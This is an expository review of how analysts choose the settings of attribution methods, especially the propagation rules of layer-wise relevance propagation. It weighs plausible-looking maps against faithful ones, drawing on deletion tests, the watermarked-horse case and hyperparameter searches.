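# Choosing the settings of attribution methods by how plausible the explanations look

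## Attribution maps, their settings, and what makes an explanation faithful

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel of an image, a word of a sentence, a column of a table) a score for its contribution to that output. With images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called an attribution map. Every attribution method has settings, which are numbers and formulas that the analyst chooses and that the model did not learn. The correct explanation is usually unknown, so analysts can't choose the settings by checking maps against it. They can still judge whether a map makes sense, and it is easy to prefer one that does. The question is whether researchers have chosen settings because the resulting maps matched what people expected, and whether those maps describe the model less accurately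 as a result.

### Model, input and settings

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an input and a model and returns one score for each dimension of the input. This definition leaves the method's settings implicit. With the settings included, an explanation is E(f, x, s), where f is the model, x the input and s the settings. Two analysts with the same model and input can get different maps if they choose different settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) groups these settings into five kinds of choice: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as neighbours, and which quantity to pass back through the network. It concludes that no attribution method is free of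 such assumptions.

The plain gradient of an image classifier is about as simple as attribution gets. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for a class c is S = w·x + b. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it, with weights

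w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x₀.

One backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. A large value at a pixel means a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

Even this method has settings. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and a map needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Adding up the three signed values would also be defensible, and it can reverse the order of importance. Take one pixel with derivatives 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 and another with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. By largest absolute value the first pixel matters more (0.5 against 0.3); by signed sum the second does (0.9 against 0.1). They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of each image, and they differentiated the raw class score. Had they differentiated the probability P that the network computes from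 the scores of all classes, the formula would have been

∂P/∂x = P (∂S/∂x − Σₖ Pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂x),

where the sum runs over every class k. A pixel can then score highly because it counts against a rival class.

The same paper contains an early example of such a choice. Simonyan and colleagues also used a companion technique that generates an image to maximize a class's raw score. They tried maximizing the class's probability instead, but found the results "not visually prominent". They also had a principled reason to prefer the raw score, since a procedure can raise one class's probability merely by lowering the other scores. Both considerations favoured the raw score, and a reader cannot tell how much each influenced the choice.

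Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found many attribution methods highly sensitive to their settings, including the random seed. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The horse and the watermark

An explanation can be good in two different senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that the literature uses several names for one property and also uses one name for several properties. "Fidelity", for instance, often means faithfulness.

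A well-known case shows how much the two can differ. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which a classifier must recognise twenty kinds of object, including horses. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. They performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older design. But the attribution maps for the older design concentrated on the lower left corner of certain pictures, which contained a photographer's copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. The photographs came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable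 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures there very often had such a mark. The benchmark's organisers and participants overlooked the watermarks for years.

For one of these pictures, a faithful map of why the Fisher vector classifier answered "horse" would mark the small watermark in the corner. Most people would suspect a fault in that map and would call one that marked the horse and its rider a good explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that the classifier relied on the watermark by editing pictures, without using any map. When they erased the watermark, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier found one. Erasing the watermark hardly changed the deep network's answer. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, because the heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation,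 a method that has settings of its own.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Human labels, such as an outline drawn around the horse, do not help either, because they show what the model ought to use. Explanations can also help users work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where faithfulness has legal weight, as when a judge reads an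 explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending.

They add that any explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to every method. Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees, and a badly chosen setting lowers it without necessarily making the whole map false.

### Testing a map by removing pixels

If people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, the evidence has to come from the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected to the common practice of scoring a map by how well it matches an object that a person has marked. A classifier might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a map that correctly marked the road would then score lower. They proposed two tests that do not involve people.

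The deletion test starts with the whole image and removes pixels a few at a time, beginning with those that have the highest attribution scores. After each removal, the tester runs the model again and records the probability of the class. If the map marks the pixels the model relies on, the probability falls fast and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with an image that has nothing recognisable in it and puts pixels back in order of importance, so a good map makes the probability rise fast and the area is large. In the watermark case, a map that marks the corner should do well on deletion, because the pixels the classifier relies on are removed first. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adds a useful control, a "map" of random noise, which any real map should beat.

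"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring would delete too little. They started insertion from a blurred image because pixels inserted on a plain canvas create sharp edges, and the classifier may mistake an oval patch on a grey background for a balloon. These reasons are sensible, but they show that the test, like the attribution methods, has settings that someone must choose.

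Those settings can decide the result. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than fifteen attribution methods with over 2,000 images, and changing only the replacement value changed how the methods ranked. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its brightness, so methods that multiply the gradient by the input rank best. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, which doesn't depend on the pixel's brightness, so the plain gradient ranks best. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but for a poor reason, since 80% of its score came from images far outside the model's training data.

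Recent work has found the same weakness elsewhere. In a study of breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the order of the two best methods under deletion depended on the replacement. For language models, *ICE* (2026) gives one model's explanations a faithfulness score of 86.4% when the test deletes words and 42.6% when it fills the gaps with retrieved text. More generally, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Deletion and insertion are still in common use, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tries more than one replacement to see how much the scores change. That is a reasonable approach, but an analyst who picks the replacement after seeing the scores can still steer the result, through the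 settings of the test instead of those of the map.

These tests are flawed, but researchers can use them to check whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful. The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that they are. *ICE* compared the words that attribution methods selected with the words that people had marked as the reason for an answer. Across several language models, the correlation between that overlap and measured faithfulness was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the comparison could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not one much above 0.14. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with a known shortcut and found that classifiers with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut. Nielsen and colleagues found that models hardened against noise can produce more convincing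 maps without being more explainable by the study's measure of faithfulness.

For an ordinary trained model, there is usually no correct attribution map to tune the settings against. Training a model on artificial images in which a chosen shape determines the label may not solve this, because the model can learn to use only some of the features the designer intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter, but the trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand, which gives a known correct answer, but for a network that nobody would deploy.

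### Choices that stay open until the results are in

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call this kind of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom". The term covers the defensible choices that an analyst can still make after seeing the data. A small example is the cut-off below which a reaction time counts as suspiciously fast. In roughly thirty psychology articles, they found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others. None is clearly wrong, so an analyst can choose whichever gives the result they want.

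To show what flexible analysis can produce, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment with twenty students and truthfully reported that those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard another tune. They also simulated data with no real effect, where a test at the usual threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 61% when a researcher used four common freedoms together: measuring a second outcome, adding a few participants, controlling for gender and dropping a condition. This behaviour needs only an ambiguous choice and a person who hopes for a certain result, and Simmons and colleagues insist that it is "not the by-product of malicious intent".

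*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if different data would have led the same researcher to run another. The same applies to an analyst who computes a single attribution map, sees that it highlights the horse, and stops. This analyst can truthfully report trying only one setting, but might have suspected the noise level and adjusted it if the map had highlighted the corner instead.

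People who develop methods have this habit too, not only those who apply them. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and argue that most published studies of computational methods are exploratory, even when they look like tests of a claim fixed beforehand. Picard and colleagues say that early evaluations in attribution research were mostly visual, with a good deal of confirmation bias.

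Suppose a classifier relies on the watermark, but the analyst expects it to rely on the horse. Suppose also that each setting has a 20% chance of marking the horse by accident, perhaps because the method responds to strong edges and the horse has many. With 12 independent settings, the chance that none marks the horse is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 93%. An analyst who stops at the first map that marks the horse will look at fewer than five maps on average.

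Real settings are not independent. Neighbouring noise levels give similar maps, which lowers the probability that at least one map highlights the expected object by accident. If the 12 settings fell into three groups with identical maps inside each group, the probability would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If all 12 gave the same map, it would be 20%. Simmons and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulations, where testing two correlated outcomes and their average gave a false-positive rate of 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The 20% is also an assumption, because nobody knows how often a given attribution method highlights the expected object by accident, whereas a significance test has a known error rate when there is no effect.

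Choosing a setting because its map looks plausible weakens the map as evidence of what the classifier uses. Suppose a reader thinks the classifier is equally likely to use the horse or the watermark. Suppose also that 90% of settings mark the horse when the classifier uses it, and 20% mark the horse when the classifier uses the watermark. If the analyst fixed one setting in advance, a map that marks the horse raises the probability of "horse" from 50% to 82%. If the analyst picked the same map from 12 independent settings, the probability rises only to about 52%, because at least one setting was nearly certain to mark the horse in either case. Fixing the setting before looking at any maps, which researchers call preregistration when they put the plan on public record, preserves the map's value as evidence.

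### When a convincing map is a fair guide

It can still be reasonable to prefer the setting that looks right when there is independent evidence that the model uses what people use. The deep network in the horse study comes close to meeting this condition. Its output barely changed when the watermark was removed, which rules out the most suspicious alternative. That edit alone does not rule out the hurdles or the rider, which would need to be covered in turn. If the network still classified the picture as a horse with only the horse left, and stopped doing so when the horse was removed, a setting whose map marked the horse would be better for that network on those pictures. This reasoning does not extend to the pictures the network gets wrong, where people's expectations are the weakest guide to what the model used and an explanation is most useful.

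Plausibility is also the right standard when a map isn't meant to explain the model. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to locate objects in photographs. The correct answer in that task is the object's outline, so it is reasonable to tune the settings towards it. This becomes a problem when someone then presents the tuned map as an account of what the classifier relied on.

Three questions apply to any reported case. The first is whether the setting changes the explanation. If the maps barely differ, it doesn't matter how the setting was chosen. The second is how the researchers chose it. They sometimes say they went by how the result looked, but often they give a value without a reason, and then a convenient choice is weak evidence of a motivated one. The third is whether the choice made the explanation less faithful. Answering that requires an edit to the input, a deletion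 test or a known answer, and the check must not itself reward the map for matching what people expected.

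## Propagation rules in layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps in the horse study came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score. At each step, it divides a neuron's score among that neuron's inputs, using a formula called a propagation rule. Analysts can choose among several rules and use a different one in each layer. LRP is a good case to begin with because some of its inventors have written fairly openly about how the choice of rules came about.

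### Passing relevance backwards

*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, starts from a linear classifier, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, where the contribution of feature i is Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. It treats three properties of these scores as desirable in an explanation. The scores add up to the output, apart from the constant b, a property known as conservation. Each score depends on the feature's value in this input as well as on its weight. A positive score marks evidence for the class, and a negative score marks evidence against it.

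Most neurons in a deep network add up their weighted inputs and pass on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not (the ReLU function). The network as a whole is not linear, so LRP applies the linear idea to one neuron at a time. The analyst first runs the image through the network and records every neuron's activation. The analyst then picks one output, usually the raw score of a class, and treats that score as the relevance of the output neuron.

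Suppose neuron i has activation xᵢ and feeds neuron j in the next layer through the weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and all the contributions to neuron j add up to zⱼ. The basic rule gives neuron i a share of j's relevance in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

The sum runs over j because neuron i usually feeds many neurons and receives a share of relevance from each. The analyst repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Each neuron passes on all the relevance it receives, so the relevance in each layer adds up to the original output, except for whatever the constants in the network absorb.

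### One neuron under six settings

The other rules change only the share zᵢⱼ / zⱼ. In the formulas below, z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, z⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and the sums run over all inputs k of neuron j.

- The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, away from zero: zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)). This weakens the effect of small and noisy sums.
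- The gamma rule gives positive contributions extra weight: (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺).
- The alpha-beta rule divides up the positive and negative contributions separately: α·zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁻, with α − β = 1.
- The flat rule ignores the contributions and gives each of the n inputs the same share, 1/n.

Take a neuron with relevance 1 and two inputs, one contributing +3 and the other −2.

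| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2 | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the epsilon rule fails to conserve the total. Conservation is therefore little help in choosing a rule, because the other five give different results for whether the second input counted heavily against the neuron, slightly against it, not at all, or in its favour.

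For a single neuron, the basic rule gives the right answer. Without the second input, the sum would have been 3 instead of 1, and the rule describes this reduction exactly. But its scores become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the second input contributed −2.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the basic rule would assign 30 and −29. The gamma rule with γ = 1 would assign 1.94 and −0.94, and α = 1, β = 0 would still assign 1 and 0. In a network with many layers, the basic rule's large opposite scores multiply and fill the map with speckle.

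Mathematical theory narrows the choice somewhat. The gamma rule with γ = 0 is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches α = 1, β = 0, so an analyst can move smoothly between the two. The setting α = 1, β = 0 can also be derived by approximating the relevance of each neuron with a simpler function, but the derivation assumes that activations are positive, and the class scores at the output may not be. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) recasts the backward pass as a game between two players and obtains both gradients and the whole alpha-beta family from different equilibria. This shows how the rules are related, but an analyst still has to pick an equilibrium.

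### How the composite became standard

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network, and Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting problems in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. Using the basic rule in every layer of a ReLU network gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. This works for shallow networks, but in deep ones the gradient becomes erratic, an effect known as gradient shattering, and the maps look speckled. Using the alpha-beta rule in every layer avoids the speckle and produces "visually pleasing" maps, but they hardly change when the analyst selects a different class.

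Researchers then began to combine rules. In the usual composite, they apply the basic or epsilon rule to the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 to the convolutional layers below, and often the flat rule to the layer next to the pixels. Kohlbrenner and colleagues count the horse study among the works that combined rules this way. According to *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025), such choices rest on intuitions that nobody had rigorously validated. One is that neurons in the upper layers respond to several classes at once, so a rule that stays close to the raw activations suits them. Another is that the middle layers stack many filters and so benefit from a rule that suppresses weak contributions.

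Kohlbrenner and colleagues write more directly that a best practice had "tacitly emerged", based on "humanly observed evidence alone". Three of them, Alexander Binder, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin (who then published as Sebastian Bach), had helped to invent LRP, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of the evidence. They also cite a study of tissue images in which the flat rule made the maps easier for human investigators to read. Applying this rule to more layers makes the map coarser, and applying it to every convolutional layer turns fine detail such as fur into a broad patch over the animal.

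In outline, researchers chose the setting by looking at the maps and preferring those with less noise and a clearer difference between classes. The preference for less noise is mostly a matter of taste, although noise can also hide information. A difference between classes is a better reason, because a map that stays the same for every class can't be explaining the score of any particular class.

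Software now includes preset choices of rules. A tutorial for Zennit, an open-source library for computing attribution maps, applies a ready-made composite called EpsilonPlusFlat. A user who follows the tutorial may never compare rules, by eye or otherwise, and so relies on the judgement of whoever chose the preset.

### Measuring how much relevance falls on the object

Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to measure the quality of explanations numerically instead of relying on visual impressions. They used two image classifiers, VGG-16 and the shallower CaffeNet. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and CaffeNet on about 10,000 pictures from Pascal VOC 2007, the benchmark with the watermarked horses. People had drawn boxes around the objects in both collections.

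Their measure is the inside-total ratio

µ = R_in / R_tot,

where R_in is the positive relevance inside the box and R_tot is all the positive relevance in the image. It is a localisation score, meaning that it rewards a map for falling on the object a person has marked. A map that spreads its relevance evenly gets a high µ if the object fills most of the picture, so they also computed a weighted version,

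µ_w = µ · (S_tot / S_in),

where S_tot and S_in are the areas of the image and the box. If an object fills a quarter of the picture and receives half of the relevance, µ is 0.5 and µ_w is 2. A uniform map would score 0.25 and 1. An object that fills 80% of the picture can never bring µ_w above 1.25, so small objects have most of the influence on the weighted average.

| Method | ImageNet µ | ImageNet µ_w | Pascal µ | Pascal µ_w |
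|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 0.714 | 1.902 | 0.532 | 2.716 |
| Composite, α = 1, no flat rule | 0.690 | 1.704 | 0.539 | 2.664 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.710 | 1.640 | 0.470 | 1.943 |
| α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 0.699 | 1.609 | 0.403 | 1.486 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 0.632 | 1.347 | 0.480 | 2.128 |
| Uniform map | 0.547 | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 |

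Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. On ImageNet, it scores 0.710 on the unweighted ratio µ, almost matching the best composite's 0.714. The gap is clearer on the weighted ratio, at 1.640 against 1.902. The unweighted ratio leaves little room for methods to differ on ImageNet because the objects are large, and even a uniform map scores 0.547. On Pascal VOC, the composites lead by a wide margin on both ratios.

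The results support a composite over a single rule, but it is less clear which composite is best. On ImageNet, the composite with α = 1 scores higher than guided backpropagation on the weighted ratio but lower on the unweighted one. Its unweighted ratio is also lower than that of α = 1, β = 0 in every layer, one of the configurations it was meant to improve on. On Pascal VOC, adding the flat rule at the input raised the weighted ratio of the composite with α = 2 from 2.475 to 2.716, but lowered that of the composite with α = 1 from 2.664 to 2.598. Of the single rules, the basic rule does much better than α = 1, β = 0 on Pascal VOC and much worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to the greater depth of VGG-16, which makes the basic rule noisier, and to the Pascal pictures that show several kinds of object, which hurt α = 1, β = 0 because it marks all of them.

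So the setting clearly changes the explanation. The remaining question is whether the better-scoring maps are also more faithful.

### From marking the object to representing the model

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that the composite "better represents the model's reasoning". A score for marking objects supports this only if the models rely on the objects. They acknowledge that they must assume their networks base decisions mainly on the object, and they cite the horse study as a warning that neither dataset is free of misleading context.

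They also tested the assumption without using any attribution map. For each picture they made one copy with the box painted over in the average colour and another with everything outside the box painted over, and recorded how far the raw score of the true class fell. Covering the object lowered the score more than covering the background for boxes of every size, and the difference was greatest for small objects. The result for small objects is the most convincing because covering the background lowered the score less even though it removed many more pixels, nine times as many when the object fills a tenth of the picture.

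This defence is reasonable, and better than most papers on attribution offer. It shows that for these two networks, on average, a map should put much of its relevance on the object, so a method that put most of it elsewhere would need an explanation. The basic rule's low score on ImageNet is therefore some evidence against it, especially together with the independent reasons to expect noise.

But a network that relies mainly on the object may still use the surroundings. If it takes 70% of its evidence from the object and 30% from the surroundings, a faithful map should have a µ of roughly 0.7. A map with a µ of 0.9 would be less accurate, yet the test would rank it higher. The occlusion experiment doesn't establish the correct value, so we can't tell whether a move from 0.69 to 0.71 makes the map more or less faithful to the network. A program that ignored the network and filled in the box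 would get a perfect score. Guided backpropagation comes close to ignoring the network, since its maps can stay much the same when the network's weights are random, and it still scored within 0.004 of the best composite on ImageNet.

The average also hides exceptions. If the twenty Pascal classes were equally common and a fifth of the horse pictures carried the watermark, watermarked horses would make up about 1% of the measurements. A network could depend on the watermark in all of them and still pass the occlusion check easily. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also computed each map for the true class, even when the network had predicted a different one. For a misclassified picture, the test gives a map a higher score for marking the object, even though the network may have failed to recognise it.

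Kohlbrenner and colleagues did not run a deletion test on the maps, which would have addressed the question more directly. In 2023, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues ran a similar test in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, blurring regions of each image in order of relevance and measuring how far the class score fell. They also measured localisation. They compared α = 1, β = 0 in every layer with two ready-made composites, one built around the epsilon rule and one around α = 2, β = 1.

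On three of the four networks tested in their original form (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0), the composite with α = 2 was the most faithful of the three settings but had the lowest share of its top-ranked pixels inside the object's box. On VGG-16, for instance, it scored 0.38 for faithfulness and 0.63 for localisation, while α = 1, β = 0 scored 0.35 and 0.70. An analyst who chose by this measure of localisation would have rejected the most faithful setting on these three networks.

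These differences are small, and a second measure of localisation gives a different order. Pahde and colleagues also measured the share of total relevance inside the box, which is closer to Kohlbrenner's µ. By this measure, the composite with α = 2 came first on ResNet-18 and tied for first on EfficientNet-B0. The results show that localisation and faithfulness can diverge on ordinary networks, and that whether they do depends on the localisation score used. They do not show that good localisation makes a map unfaithful.

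### Carrying the rule to a model that uses the background

The inference is weakest where people most want to use it, such as on a classifier that may rely on a watermark. An analyst might adopt the composite because it scored well on VGG-16 and then apply it to such a classifier. But the occlusion check justified the localisation score only for VGG-16 and CaffeNet. It did not cover the new classifier, where a faithful map might have to score badly.

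In a hypothetical comparison, an accurate rule puts exactly as much relevance on the object as the model takes from it, while a biased rule also moves half of the remaining relevance onto the object, perhaps because it responds to strong edges. On a model that takes 80% of its evidence from the object, the accurate rule has a µ of 0.8 and the biased rule has 0.9, so the biased rule scores better on the localisation test. On a classifier that takes 10% of its evidence from the horse and the rest from the watermark, the accurate rule has a µ of 0.1 and the biased rule has 0.55. An analyst using the biased rule would see more than half of the relevance on the horse and might well decide that the classifier was sound.

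Kohlbrenner's experiment cannot show whether the composite behaves like the biased rule, because both imaginary rules would look good on a model that uses the object. LRP did reveal the watermark in the horse study, so the method does not always pull relevance towards the expected object. However, the classifier that relied on the watermark was a Fisher vector classifier, which has no stack of convolutional layers to apply the composite to. LRP's success there is therefore little evidence of how the composite would behave on a deep network with the same fault.

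An analyst who suspects a background cue could first make edits like those in the horse study, then keep only the rules whose maps agree with the results. The analyst could also choose the rule using data with a known answer, such as the synthetic climate data that researchers have used to score several LRP rules. Both approaches would select the rule for what matters here, its behaviour on models that rely on the wrong cue.

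### Why positive-only rules lose the class

The choice of rule also affects whether maps distinguish one class from another. Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed separate maps for "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" from a picture of a cat and a dog. When they used one rule in every layer, either the basic rule or α = 1, β = 0, the two maps marked much the same areas. When they used the composite, each map marked the right animal more strongly. They describe the composite's maps as closer to an "intuitive expectation", on the assumption that the network understands objects.

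The failure of α = 1, β = 0 has a mathematical reason. This rule never assigns negative relevance, so each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs by percentage. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to input A and 30% to input B, and the second passes 40% to A and 60% to B. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, A receives 70%, and if it starts on the second, A receives 40%, a gap of 30 percentage points. After another layer with the same percentages, A's share is 61% in one case and 52% in the other, a gap of 9 points. After five layers the gap is about a quarter of a point. The result then hardly depends on where the relevance started, although the starting point is what distinguishes "cat" from "dog".

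Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends towards one whose columns all point in the same direction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf used this argument in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) to explain why many backward attribution methods lose information about later layers. In their experiments, maps from α = 1, β = 0 and several related methods hardly changed when they altered the weights of those layers. An image classifier's later layers turn general features into a decision about a class, so a map that doesn't depend on them can show which parts of the picture activated the network without showing why the network classified it as a cat.

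Rules that keep negative relevance preserve the difference between classes, but they can also amplify noise. If the first neuron passed on 3 and −2 and the second −1 and 2, the gap in what A receives would be 4 after one layer and 16 after two. Small irregularities can grow in the same way. The composite therefore has a justification that does not depend on how the maps look. The basic or epsilon rule near the output preserves the difference between classes, and the positive rules in the layers below stop the noise from growing.

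Pahde and colleagues measured how much the map depends on the class by comparing the map for the true class with the map for another class picked at random. On VGG-16, using α = 1, β = 0 in every layer gave a similarity score of 1.00, meaning the two maps were practically the same. The composites scored 0.57 and 0.59. Yet α = 1, β = 0 also had the highest share of top-ranked pixels inside the object's box, at 0.70 against 0.69 and 0.63 for the composites. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a map that marks the object shows how the model reached its answer.

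Pahde and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons of maps for different classes. A picture with one object may give similar maps for several classes because the network uses that object to score all of them. This is a fair point for most ImageNet pictures, so the picture with a cat and a dog is a better test, since faithful maps for those two classes should mark different regions.

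Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, see a related property as a strength. They proved that the alpha-beta rule limits the total positive relevance, and that this limit depends on β and the number of layers but not on the size of the network's weights. The gradient has no such limit, and averages of gradient maps over noisy copies of an image can take much longer to settle. They suggest that this robustness explains why LRP maps change so little when a randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones.

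The explanation is compatible with the one from Sixt and colleagues, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because a limit on the total relevance does not determine which pixels receive it. Calling a map robust does not make it a better explanation of the network if it keeps marking the same pixels after the tester has destroyed what the network learned.

### Letting an algorithm choose

One remedy for choosing rules by eye is to have a computer choose them by a stated criterion. Pahde and colleagues did this for the gamma rule on VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided the network into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ in each, from 0 to 10. They ran all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations on two versions of the network, for a total of 2,592.

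The two versions compute the same function, but the second merges batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, into neighbouring layers. Because LRP works through the network layer by layer, its maps can depend on this difference. In a separate comparison, the merge raised the faithfulness of α = 1, β = 0 on DenseNet-121 from 0.15 to 0.31, but lowered the faithfulness of the composite with α = 2 on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20. How the network is implemented is therefore another setting, which few readers of a heatmap would think to ask about.

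Pahde and colleagues scored the combinations on faithfulness, localisation, concentration of relevance on few pixels, stability under small changes to the input, and difference between classes. They did not combine these into a single target, and the best setting depended on the criterion. A large γ in the layers nearest the pixels was good for faithfulness, localisation and concentration. The γ in the fully connected layers mattered most for the difference between classes, as expected from the argument about later layers. They printed maps for the best and worst settings, but chose those settings by score. Human expectations affected the scores only through localisation, which depends on boxes that people drew. A search that optimised only localisation would automate the preference for plausible maps while looking objective because it used numbers.

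Zhang and colleagues' method, EVO-LRP, searches more widely. It draws 100 candidate settings at random, scores them, shifts towards the better ones and draws again, for up to 300 rounds. A single search can try up to 30,000 settings, and each search used a batch of just 64 images. Zhang and colleagues ran separate searches on VGG-16 targeting faithfulness, concentration of relevance, and stability. They used one type of rule throughout the network and let its parameter vary by layer.

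They report large gains, but the faithfulness figures are hard to interpret. They define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report 1.46 for their tuned alpha-beta rule and 2.24 for a competing method. Taking the absolute value is also strange, because a map that ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order would get a perfect score. For the epsilon rule, the tuned setting scored 0.058 and the untuned basic rule scored 0.086. The search could have chosen an ε close to zero, which is nearly the basic rule, so the tuned setting should have done at least about as well. Perhaps 64 images were too few, or the two implementations differed in some other way. The only version of LRP they compared against was the basic rule, so the results also don't show whether the search improves on the composites that experts had chosen by eye.

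Finally, Zhang and colleagues added together the maps from the three searches, after subtracting the relevance that all classes shared, and clipped the most extreme values. They praised the combined map as "visibly sharper, less noisy, and more semantically aligned" than the alternatives. They reported scores only for the separate searches, so the case for the combined map rests on its appearance. They also noticed that maps tuned for concentration traced the outlines of objects, and took this as a hint that the network may recognise objects by their contours. The outlines could just as well be a result of the search, which rewarded putting relevance on few pixels, as an outline does.

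The 2026 version of the paper by Binder and colleagues includes a smaller but cleaner check. They compared suitable values of β and γ with extreme ones, rather than searching for a best setting, using a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Faithfulness became worse when β was too high and when γ was too low. The printed examples illustrate the difference, but the main evidence is the deletion curves. Negative relevance plays a large part at both of these extremes, so the preference for cleaner maps, which led researchers towards positive rules, has some support from a test that does not rely on visual judgment.

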